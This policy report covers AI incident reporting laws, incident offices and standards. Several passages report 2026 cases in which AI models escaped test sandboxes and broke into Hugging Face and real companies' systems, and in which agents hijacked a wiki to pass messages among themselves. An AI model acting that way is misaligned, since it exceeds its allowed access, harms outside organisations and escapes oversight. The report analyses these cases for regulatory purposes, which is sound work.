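"Large scale" is also hard to apply in practice, because a rejected applicant sees one refusal and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. A number is easier to apply. For example, a rule could require a report when the same fault has wrongly denied a loan, job or benefit to ten or more people. Ten is arbitrary, but a bank can check whether it has reached that number, and a customer's complaint that exposes one wrong refusal gives the bank a reason to look for others.

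### Near misses and unreleased models

None of the four binding laws in the table requires a report for a near miss as such. The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. According to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers include near-miss data only when it is relevant to a serious incident they are already reporting.

The biggest test of these rules so far came from a model that was not on sale. In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their sandbox through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine whether OpenAI had to report this in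 California, New York or Illinois, whose definitions are identical. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophe, such as one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk"

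Nobody died or suffered injury, so only the last could apply, and all its conditions must hold at once. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have used deception, but doubt that a break-in with little damage shows a greater risk of catastrophe. They object that a company would often have to investigate to find out whether the conditions hold, when the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, regards the narrower law as a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

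European law has a different gap, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes the dispute over what this means when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

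A second OpenAI case involved no obvious harm. The company's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months in the spring of 2026 and wrote about 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to each other. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no clear deadline for reporting misbehaviour that causes no harm. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not disclose when it received the report.

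Arnold and Llerena propose wider triggers, covering events that are unexpected, reveal dangerous abilities or expose a safety failure, whether or not anyone suffers harm. This suits California, where the developers are. An importing country is unlikely to learn about a test inside an American company, so its own rule should concentrate on near misses in hospitals and banks, such as a pharmacist noticing that a chatbot has recommended ten times the safe dose. Full reports on every near miss would overwhelm a small office. Even the chatbot in the earlier example, with about 2,000 dangerous answers a year, could produce about 38 near misses a week. A quarterly count with a few examples would show whether the number is rising.

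### Who notices the harm

Article 73 places the main duty on the provider, but the hospital deploying the system is the first to know about a death. The Act therefore requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft guidance takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

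The wording on deadlines is less helpful, because the period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital waits three weeks before telling anyone about a death, the provider's deadline may pass before the provider hears of it. It would be simpler to give each organisation its own deadline, starting when that organisation first suspects a link between the AI system and the incident.

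The developer of the underlying model is even further removed from incidents. Signatories of the Code must look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media and research papers, and must tell customers and users how to report them. But developers can miss incidents even in their own operations. Outside researchers discovered the German wiki, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. A reporting duty should therefore come with a channel for everyone else. California has one that lets members of the public report critical safety incidents.

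### Two deaths from one triage assistant

Suppose a company in Dublin sells hospitals in Porto and Thessaloniki a triage assistant that runs on a Californian developer's frontier model. On 3 March 2028 the assistant places a man with chest pain in Porto in the lowest urgency group. The nurse follows the advice, and the man dies in the waiting room. On 9 March the hospital connects his death with the advice. In April a woman in Thessaloniki dies because of the same fault.

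The AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, so the Dublin company has a provider's duties. Under the draft guidance, the Porto hospital has until 10 March to tell the company. The company must report to the Portuguese authority by 19 March, or by 20 March if the period starts when the company itself becomes aware of the incident. It must also start investigating, and must inform the authority before altering the assistant in a way that could hide the cause. The woman's death requires a second report, to the Greek authority.

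The second death could also shorten the deadline to two days, which is the limit for a "widespread infringement". That term includes unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the provider's own. Portugal and Greece would meet the two-state requirement, and the draft guidance lists public health as a collective interest. But two deaths may not amount to harm to public health, and the company must also have broken EU law. A cautious company would send a short first report within two days and complete it later, as the Act allows.

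The reports would go elsewhere in two other cases. If the assistant counts as a medical device, as many such tools probably will, Article 73 covers only breaches of rights, and the company reports the deaths under the rules for medical devices. If the Californian developer had built both the model and the assistant, and the assistant were not a medical device, the developer would report both deaths to the AI Office. Under a rule added in July 2026, the Office then informs the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which might be neither Portugal nor Greece.

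The Californian developer has its own duty under Article 55 if the model is one of the largest. Under the Code, it must report a death involving its model within ten days of learning that the model was involved. But Article 73 does not require the Dublin company to tell the developer about that involvement.

Almost none of this falls under California's law. The hospitals and the Dublin company have no duty to report because they did not train the model. The developer has no critical safety incident to report because the assistant gave bad advice while working normally. Even 60 such deaths would probably not count, since they would be separate incidents. They would become reportable only if the developer found, for example, that the model had been deceiving it in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. The Porto nurse could report through the public channel, but under the text at CounselStack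 the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports, so it may ignore hers.

Neither law would require anyone to warn a hospital in Lusaka that uses the same assistant. The Dublin company reports each death to the authorities where it happened. Zambia would need its own rule to make a supplier report there or pass on a warning.

### What the report contains

California's form needs only four entries: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Filling it in takes a developer very little effort, but a regulator could not tell from it whether other people are still in danger.

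The EU Code lists nine items for a signatory to report. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the signatory's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. An analysis of the root cause and any related patterns can follow. The signatory sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can leave gaps, as long as it records them. Staged reporting is sensible because in the first week a company knows who died but often hasn't established the cause. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* suggests adding a clear field that shows whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

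*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Any incident report form should include these questions. A question about where else the product is in use would be especially valuable for African states, since a reseller often supplies several neighbouring countries.

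### Industry's objections

Companies complain that they must report the same failure to several authorities. An electricity company in the EU whose AI system cuts power to a district may have to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report a month later under cybersecurity law, plus another notice under the law on critical services. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have also had to report severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Article 73 of the EU AI Act reduces the overlap by requiring reports only of rights breaches where another law imposes an equivalent reporting duty. However, a company must study several laws to find out which form to use, and makers of lifts or toys may still have to report twice.

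Filing one form with one office would be simpler, and that office can forward the form to the data protection authority or the cybersecurity team. Similarly, California's Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's.

**Legal exposure.** A report may help a victim's family sue, and Latham & Watkins mentions civil claims as well as fines. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law-firm group act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. A law can ensure it does by barring courts from treating the report as evidence of fault. The protection should not cover the underlying records, because a company could then keep a fatal error out of court by describing it in a report.

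**Trade secrets.** A detailed report can reveal how a product works or how to attack it. California exempts reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Confidentiality answers this objection well, but Arnold and Llerena warn that information has little value if it stays inside one agency with limited powers. They also note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. The AU could seek one such agreement on behalf of its members, which would be easier than negotiating up to 55 separate agreements.

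### The price of silence

A fine for failing to report has to outweigh what a company gains by keeping quiet. Suppose a supplier expects to lose $200,000 in sales if it reports a death, and sees a 10% chance that the regulator will find out otherwise. If that happens, it loses the sales and pays the fine as well. Silence is cheaper unless

0.10 × (fine + $200,000) > $200,000

so the fine must exceed $1.8 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would fall short. Latham & Watkins put the EU's maximum at €15 million or 3% of turnover, which would be enough here, but a small African regulator would struggle to collect such a sum from a foreign company.

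Raising the chance of discovery to 50% cuts the necessary fine to $200,000. A regulator can raise that chance cheaply by requiring the hospital as well as the supplier to report, and by accepting reports from nurses and relatives. A supplier has little reason to hide a death that it knows the hospital must report.

### A draft clause

This clause follows the order of the seven questions, and "the Office" again stands for whichever existing body has the staff. A procurement rule could impose most of the clause on suppliers to the state, but covering private clinics, introducing the single form and providing the protection in court would require a law. In the triage case, the Porto hospital would have had to report by 10 March, because the assistant was still sorting patients, and the Dublin company would have had to report within a day of hearing about the death.

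1. The duties in this clause fall on every public or private organisation that uses a covered AI system in its work, and on every firm that supplies one in the country.
2. The clause covers systems that advise patients or sort them by urgency, help decide on loans, jobs or benefits, or help direct the police, whatever model they run on.
3. The organisation must report any case in which the system may have contributed to a death, a hospital admission or another serious injury, or in which one fault wrongly denied a loan, job or benefit to ten or more people. This applies even if a person made the final decision. The first notice states the date and place, the harm, the product and version, what happened, where else the product is in use and whether anyone is still at risk. The final report adds the cause and the correction. The supplier must send a copy, without patients' names, to the developer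 of the underlying model. The organisation also counts near misses and describes the three most serious.
4. From 1 January 2028, the first notice is due within 24 hours of the organisation's first suspicion if other people may still be at risk, within three days for any other death or serious injury, and within 15 days for the remaining cases. The final report is due within 60 days of the first notice, and the count of near misses every three months.
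5. All reports go to the Office on one form. The Office forwards the form to any other national authority that requires a report on the same event, and this satisfies the organisation's duty to that authority. The Office keeps personal data and trade secrets confidential, but may warn the public, other users and foreign regulators. Patients, relatives and staff may also report, and no contract may prevent them or anyone else from doing so.
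6. A report is not an admission of fault, and no court may use it as evidence of fault, although the underlying records remain available. An organisation that knowingly fails to report pays up to 2% of its annual revenue in the country, and the Office may suspend the system until the report arrives. A supplier that hides an incident may not bid for public AI contracts for two years.
7. The finance ministry funds the reporting desk. Suppliers pay for the investigation of their own systems.

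## Receiving, investigating and publishing incident reports

A reporting duty helps patients only if somebody reads the report quickly and can act on it. Under the draft clause, this is the job of "the Office". Most of the people reporting to it will be busy, worried about blame, or unsure whether an AI system caused the harm.

### From the first call to the public summary

Suppose a nurse in Lusaka rings the Office on a Friday evening because a health chatbot has told a mother to give her child an adult dose of a painkiller. The officer on duty writes down the product, the time, the language and the harm, and asks the nurse to save the conversation. Saving it matters more for AI than for most products because the supplier may change the chatbot overnight, and then nobody could reproduce the answer. If the hospital and the supplier later report the same overdose, the officer adds their forms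 to the same file so that one case doesn't count as three.

The Office should take reports by telephone, text message and paper as well as online. California's reporting channel is a secure, confidential web portal, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page of the state's Office of Emergency Services. Two features of the California law are worth copying. Developers can amend a report when they learn more, and the text at CounselStack encourages them to report incidents with smaller models that the reporting duty does not cover.

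The officer then triages the reports, sorting them by urgency according to whether anyone is still exposed, how bad the next case could be, and who can stop it. The chatbot case cannot wait until Monday, because the chatbot is still answering parents, the next child could die, and the telecom firm that resells it can switch it off. A report of one wrongly refused loan can usually be left until then. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) includes triage among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

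An urgent warning should go out before anyone knows the cause. It should name the product, describe the dangerous advice and list interim precautions, such as checking every child's dose against a printed chart. Some warnings will be false alarms, and a clinic may switch off a useful tool for a weekend. That seems acceptable when the alternative is a second overdose, but if an office raises too many false alarms, clinics will stop reading its messages.

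In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute contained an incident within roughly an hour of discovering that AI agents in its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). The institute was running the agents itself. An office that has to contact a foreign supplier will be slower, so it needs an emergency contact for each supplier before an incident occurs.

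The investigation can take weeks. Staff ask the same version the same question many times, read the supplier's logs and talk to the nurse. They are trying to find out whether the fault lies in the underlying model, the reseller's instructions, the translation or the clinic's own procedure, because each has a different remedy. When they finish, the Office publishes a short notice describing the product, the harm, the cause and the correction. The notice leaves out patients' names and anything that would help an attacker.

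Other countries should be told about an incident as soon as the first warning arrives. If the telecom firm sells the same chatbot in Malawi and Zimbabwe, the authorities there need a message on Friday night, since the published notice may be two months away.

### What the existing counts measure

Nobody knows how many AI incidents happen. The best-known public record is the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from news stories and other public material that anyone can submit. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan news worldwide and typically logs several hundred events a month, including hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. The two totals differ mainly because the two sources count differently.

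Both depend on journalists, so they tend to miss the same kinds of incident. A deepfake of a president gets into the news within hours, but a bank's AI system that rejects too many applicants from one district may never be reported. Incidents covered in English or involving famous companies are more likely to appear than a dosing error in a rural clinic. A year-on-year rise may reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from editors. These records are useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, and a drafter can search them for examples to test a definition. They cannot show how often failures occur, and a low count for an African country is very weak evidence that its systems are safe.

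Official figures from the new reporting laws should eventually be better, but none were available by early December 2026. California's portal page gives no count, and the European Commission does not seem to have published a count of the reports its AI Office receives.

California's Office of Emergency Services must send its first annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed to the legislature and the governor by 1 January 2027. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of official reports, lists a due date every year until 2038. The information in the summary must be anonymised and combined across incidents, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Since the fuller duties apply to only a handful of companies, even a sentence about "one large developer"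 may identify the company, so officials could end up publishing very little.

The first count may also be close to zero because the legal definition is narrow. A better summary would say how many reports came in, how many met the definition, why the others were set aside, and how long it usually took to get from report to warning. A government elsewhere could require all of this in one sentence, and should require the Office to publish the summary as well as send it to parliament.

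### Lessons from aviation, medicines and data breaches

American pilots have sent confidential reports of near misses to NASA since 1976. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA money, removes names from the reports and cannot punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter based on the reports, so pilots can see that someone reads them. The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month in the early years to more than 7,000.

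Incident reporting has worked less well in medicine. Doctors in many countries are supposed to report suspected side effects of drugs, but *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, found that a median of 94% went unreported. Even among serious side effects, the share was often 80% or more. *Determinants of Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (López-González and colleagues, 2009) found that many doctors believed only severe reactions were worth reporting, or feared looking foolish if the drug turned out not to be the cause.

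Personal contact can greatly increase reporting. In a randomised trial in northern Portugal, educational sessions raised doctors' reporting of adverse drug reactions about tenfold, although the effect faded with time (Figueiras et al., 2006). This suggests that an AI incident office would benefit from visiting hospitals regularly.

A legal duty to report also increases the number of reports. Australia began requiring organisations to notify serious data breaches in February 2018. The privacy regulator's *Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month Insights Report* (2019) records 964 notifications in the year from April 2018, 712% more than in the previous twelve months, when notification was voluntary. Publicity around the new law probably accounts for some of the increase. Even with a legal duty, organisations can only report breaches they have discovered.

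Protecting people who report incidents carries over well to AI, since a nurse who followed a chatbot's bad advice has the same reason to keep quiet as a pilot who misheard an instruction. Feedback carries over well too. But AI incidents are harder to discover. A pilot usually knows that two aircraft nearly collided and a doctor knows which drug the patient took, while a rejected borrower may not know that the bank used AI. Software also changes much faster than aircraft or drugs. An office that relies only on people noticing harm will miss most of it, so it should also ask banks and hospitals to search their records for patterns.

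Under-reporting also makes trends hard to interpret. If the AI office received 600 reports a year and 94% of incidents went unreported, the total would be 10,000 incidents. If hospital visits then raised the reported share from 6% to 12%, reports would double to 1,200 with no increase in harm, and a newspaper would probably call it a crisis. The finance ministry should agree in advance that more reports in the first few years are a good sign.

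### The test intrusions of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, three other large developers admitted that their own models had entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Company | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | What it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One incident in January 2026; three others, the earliest in April | 30 July (three incidents); September (the fourth) | An account of the incidents, a longer analysis of the models' behaviour, and one transcript |
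| Meta | No date given | 5 August | A statement, with a promise of a report after its investigation |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September | A statement |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began a review on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The earliest incident was by then about three months old. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents, so a law that relied on victims to report would have produced no report from either.

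The first account was also incomplete. In August, while preparing records for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its search of about 141,000 test runs had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no further case as serious. In July the company had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend, but by September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had dismissed evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic attributed the earlier claim partly to its wish to disclose quickly.

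This is a good argument for staged reporting. Other developers would have lost weeks to check their own tests if the company had waited until it was sure, and the public record would still contain the more comfortable explanation if the July account had been final. An incident office should keep every version of a report and publish what changed.

CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Google was slower to go public. The Wall Street Journal reported the story first, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), and Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) describes Google as one of the only AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google had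 told the three companies, knew of no damage and did not regard the behaviour as misalignment. Most reporting laws would count the deadline from the date Google found out, which is not given in the statement Xinhua quotes.

After tests by the same contractor, Irregular, Anthropic called its models' behaviour misaligned and Google did not. The models may have behaved differently, since Google says its model stopped once it had determined that the systems belonged to real companies. The companies may also apply different standards. Outsiders can't tell what explains the difference, because Anthropic has released one transcript and Google has published only a short statement, but an investigator with access to both companies' records could.

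The best argument for a central office is that Meta and Anthropic used the same contractor, Irregular. Its spokesperson linked Meta's case to the test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If anyone had noticed and reported the January incident at the time, a warning to Irregular's other customers might have prevented the later incidents. Countries with their own AI testers should therefore require testing firms, as well as developers, to report incidents.

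No AI reporting law clearly applied to any of the three companies. Nobody has reported a death, injury or catastrophe that would trigger California's law. Its provision on models that deceive their developer probably didn't apply to Anthropic's models, because Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight or hide evidence. New York's law was not yet in force, and the scope of the EU's exemption for testing before release is still disputed.

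Older laws may have required some incident reporting. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. If those rows concerned identifiable people, data protection law could have required the company to notify its regulator, but only after Anthropic had told the company.

On 18 November, California's government recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, citing dozens of recent escapes from test environments (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations would need legislation to take effect.

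The companies have already changed some of their practices voluntarily. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes live monitoring that stops a test when a model tries to leave the test environment, and rules for outside testers, including a check before each test that the environment is sealed. An incident office can use changes like these as a checklist when it investigates the next case.

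### How many staff an office needs

A rough estimate of staff time can show whether an incident office is affordable. If an office receives 600 reports a year and spends an hour triaging each, triage would take 600 hours. If one report in ten is serious enough for a 40-hour investigation, investigations would take another 2,400 hours. A full-time employee has about 1,500 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the office would need about two full-time employees for this work.

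600 × 1 + 60 × 40 = 3,000 hours, or two full-time staff

These figures are illustrative, and a ministry should replace them with its own after the first year. The table shows which matter most.

| Situation | Reports | Investigations | Hours | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 600 | 60 | 3,000 | 2.0 |
| Twice as many reports, all the extra ones minor | 1,200 | 60 | 3,600 | 2.4 |
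| Same number of reports, twice the serious share | 600 | 120 | 5,400 | 3.6 |
| Twice as many reports, same serious share | 1,200 | 120 | 6,000 | 4.0 |

Investigations take up 80% of the time in the starting case, so doubling the serious share from 10% to 20% raises the workload by 80%. If the budget stays at two people, they can spend 20 hours on each serious case instead of 40, or leave half of the cases uninvestigated. Minor reports take little time by comparison, so an office that discouraged them would save little money and might miss the early signs of a serious fault.

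The Office can limit the increase by grouping cases. If 60 of the 120 serious reports concern the same chatbot, one long investigation will probably explain most of them. But a single hard case can take up a large part of the year. METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents runs for eight weeks and can be extended. One person working on such a case for eight 40-hour weeks would spend 320 hours, as much as on eight ordinary investigations.

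Two people also can't answer an emergency line day and night. Keeping one person at the telephone for all 8,760 hours of the year takes about six staff. The calculation also leaves out hospital visits, translation and writing public notices. A realistic minimum is perhaps three people, plus an emergency line that another service already runs.

### Which body should host the office

That last point favours the national computer incident response team, which receives reports of cyberattacks and is used to sending warnings before it knows the full cause. Some teams already have staff on call at night. California similarly placed its AI reporting portal within its cybersecurity centre. The idea was still untried in Africa in August 2025, when Segun and colleagues found that none of the continent's teams hosted a dedicated AI safety office.

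Cyber specialists know about attacks, however, and most harm from a health chatbot or a credit-scoring system involves no attacker. For these cases they would need help from a nurse or pharmacist and from somebody who understands lending. Trust is also a problem where the team belongs to an intelligence service or a police ministry, because few nurses and even fewer journalists will want to contact it.

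A data protection authority is more used to complaints from the public and can usually demand documents from a bank, so it would naturally handle cases about loans, jobs and benefits. But a good number of African countries have no data protection law, and so no such authority. Where one exists, its powers may not cover an incident such as a wrong dose if no personal data was misused. It also fines organisations, and the threat of penalties kept American pilots from confiding in the FAA.

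The third candidate is a single desk for the whole continent. Its appeal is clearest for small states. A country with 30 reports and three investigations a year needs only 150 hours of work, a tenth of one post. An official who does this for a few weeks a year will never get good at it. Twenty such countries produce 600 reports and 60 investigations, enough work for two experienced people. The desk would also be the first to notice that one reseller's product was failing in several countries. But it could not order a hospital to hand over its logs or take a product off the market, and it would struggle to handle calls in languages such as Bemba. The African Union has been slow to make progress on its other safety commitments, which is a reason not to make every country wait for the desk.

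For most states, it seems best to start by having the computer incident response team receive reports and refer rights cases to the data protection authority and medical cases to the health regulator. If the response team answers to the security services, the data protection authority should receive the reports instead and refer cybersecurity cases to the team. Neighbouring countries that share a reseller can agree to exchange warnings immediately, without creating a new institution.

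The continental desk could then start by collecting confidential reports of near misses. Its lack of enforcement power would help because, like NASA, it could not fine anyone who reported to it. A pharmacist in Lomé who catches a tenfold overdose before the patient leaves could report it to the desk without naming the hospital, and the desk could warn every country that uses the AI product involved.

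## Choosing technical standards and checking conformity

An office investigating a faulty chatbot needs criteria for judging the supplier's work, but laws usually set requirements only in general terms. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Technical standards are meant to turn such terms into requirements an inspector can check.

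### From an adjective to a measurement

Suppose a law requires a tool that sorts emergency patients to be "accurate". Somebody first has to choose a measure, such as the share of patients whom experienced nurses would treat at once but the tool puts in the lowest urgency group. They then need a limit, say 1%, and a test method that sets how many cases to use, which hospitals they come from and who judges them. The supplier also has to keep enough records for another tester to repeat the measurement. A requirement to be "robust" can be tested in the same way, by running the cases again with misspelt symptoms or a missing temperature and counting how often the urgency group changes.

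Standards committees often agree on the method and leave the limit open, because an error rate that is tolerable for a library chatbot would be unacceptable in a hospital. But if a standard only requires suppliers to set their own accuracy target, a supplier can set it at 60% and still comply. A regulator that refers to such a standard has to set the limit itself. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing draft standards has two criteria that any drafter could use: the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible.

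The people who write technical standards are mostly experts whom national standards bodies, such as the Kenya Bureau of Standards, send to international committees. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main committee for AI. In Europe, two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, do this work.

A law can make one edition of a standard compulsory by giving its date. If the law leaves out the date, a committee abroad can change the country's rules by publishing a new edition. The EU uses a softer method called presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Other companies must prove compliance in their own way. A Texas law in force since January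 2026 gives companies a defence in court if they follow a recognised risk framework and find their own violation through an internal review.

Standards bodies earn money by selling copies of their standards, which is awkward when a standard has legal force. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that such standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public interest requires their disclosure. A government that makes a standard binding should therefore budget for a licence that lets everyone read it.

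### What the main standards show

| Standard | What it covers | Who confirms it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | How an organisation manages its AI work: policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits | An outside certifier | Whether a given model or product is safe |
| EN 18286:2026 | The quality management system that the EU AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems | The provider, or an outside assessor where the Act requires one | Whether the product is accurate, robust or secure |
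| European drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity | Requirements for the system itself and the risks it creates | Nobody until they are final | The drafts can still change |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary advice under four headings: govern, map, measure, manage | Nobody; NIST issues no certificates | Which tests to run and what score is good enough |

An auditor who checks a company against ISO/IEC 42001 reads its policies, interviews staff and samples records to find out whether the company has the required procedures and follows them. This is worth knowing about a supplier, because a company that doesn't know who approves its products will probably handle an incident badly. But a reseller can have an excellent approval procedure and still approve a chatbot that recommends an adult dose for a child. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received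 an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the following year its models broke into real companies' systems during tests. This didn't make the certificate false, because it covered how the company manages AI rather than how its models behave.

A much worse example comes from medical devices. The French firm Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, approved its quality system. The certifier visited the firm eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected an implant or the firm's business records. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers have no general duty to inspect either, unless they have evidence that a device may not meet the requirements.

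The framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is free and readable, so it makes a good first checklist for a ministry with no AI specialists. However, the US government controls its content, and in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A country whose law referred to "the latest version" would have to accept that edit.

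### How good the auditors are

Conformity assessment means checking that a product or organisation meets set requirements, and suppliers often do it themselves. Among the uses on the EU's high-risk list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor (a "notified body" in EU law). AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, many of which require a notified body.

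Accreditation provides some of the supervision that outside assessors also need. An accreditation body examines a certifier's staff, methods and independence, watches some of its audits and can withdraw its approval. Accreditation bodies also evaluate each other under international arrangements, so that buyers can trust certificates issued in other countries. This supervision started late for AI. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what certifiers need to know and do when they audit against ISO/IEC 42001, came out in July 2025. By then, ISO/IEC 42001 had been out for about nineteen months and certifiers were already auditing against it.

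An auditor's competence doesn't help much if the auditor depends on the customer. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, published in 2013, and found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. A chatbot's behaviour is harder to measure than pollution, so AI auditors have even more room to report what the customer wants.

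There is little direct evidence on AI audits. New York City has required employers since 2023 to publish independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. Employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered their tools, so many of those that published no audit may still have complied with the law.

### How Europe's standards missed the start date

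CEN and CENELEC set up their AI committee in June 2021. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Commission asked them for standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The standards were due by 30 April 2025, which would have given companies fifteen months to put them into practice before most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

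The committee missed the deadline by a wide margin. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the quality management standard and decided it could not, because the AI Act has a different purpose and concept of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk usually means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

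In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, concentrating on the six most delayed drafts. A draft could skip the final vote if it received a favourable result at the enquiry, the stage at which national members vote and comment. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure" and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next edition. The first edition may therefore contain faults already pointed out in those comments.

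The draft standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, reached the enquiry stage on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18229-1*). The cybersecurity draft was eight months late (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*). The risk management draft was also still at the enquiry stage in May (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

The first finished standard to support the Act, EN 18286, came in July 2026, over three years after the request. It covers quality management, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is overstated. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, and no other AI Act standard seems to have done so by early December. A provider can therefore use a European standard to show that it has the right procedures, but not yet that its product is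 accurate or secure.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the duties for uses on the high-risk list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The new dates also leave companies little time. The logging standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to review it, as it did for EN 18286, the standard will gain legal effect around the start of September, and companies will have three months to apply it instead of the fifteen originally planned.

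### Was the delay justified?

The case for postponing is mostly practical. Without standards, each provider has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and each national authority may guess differently. Small companies can't pay lawyers to manage this, as large ones can. The amending regulation also notes that member states were late in setting up their authorities and assessment systems, so companies would have faced duties that nobody was ready to check. It concludes that keeping the old date was not worth the extra costs.

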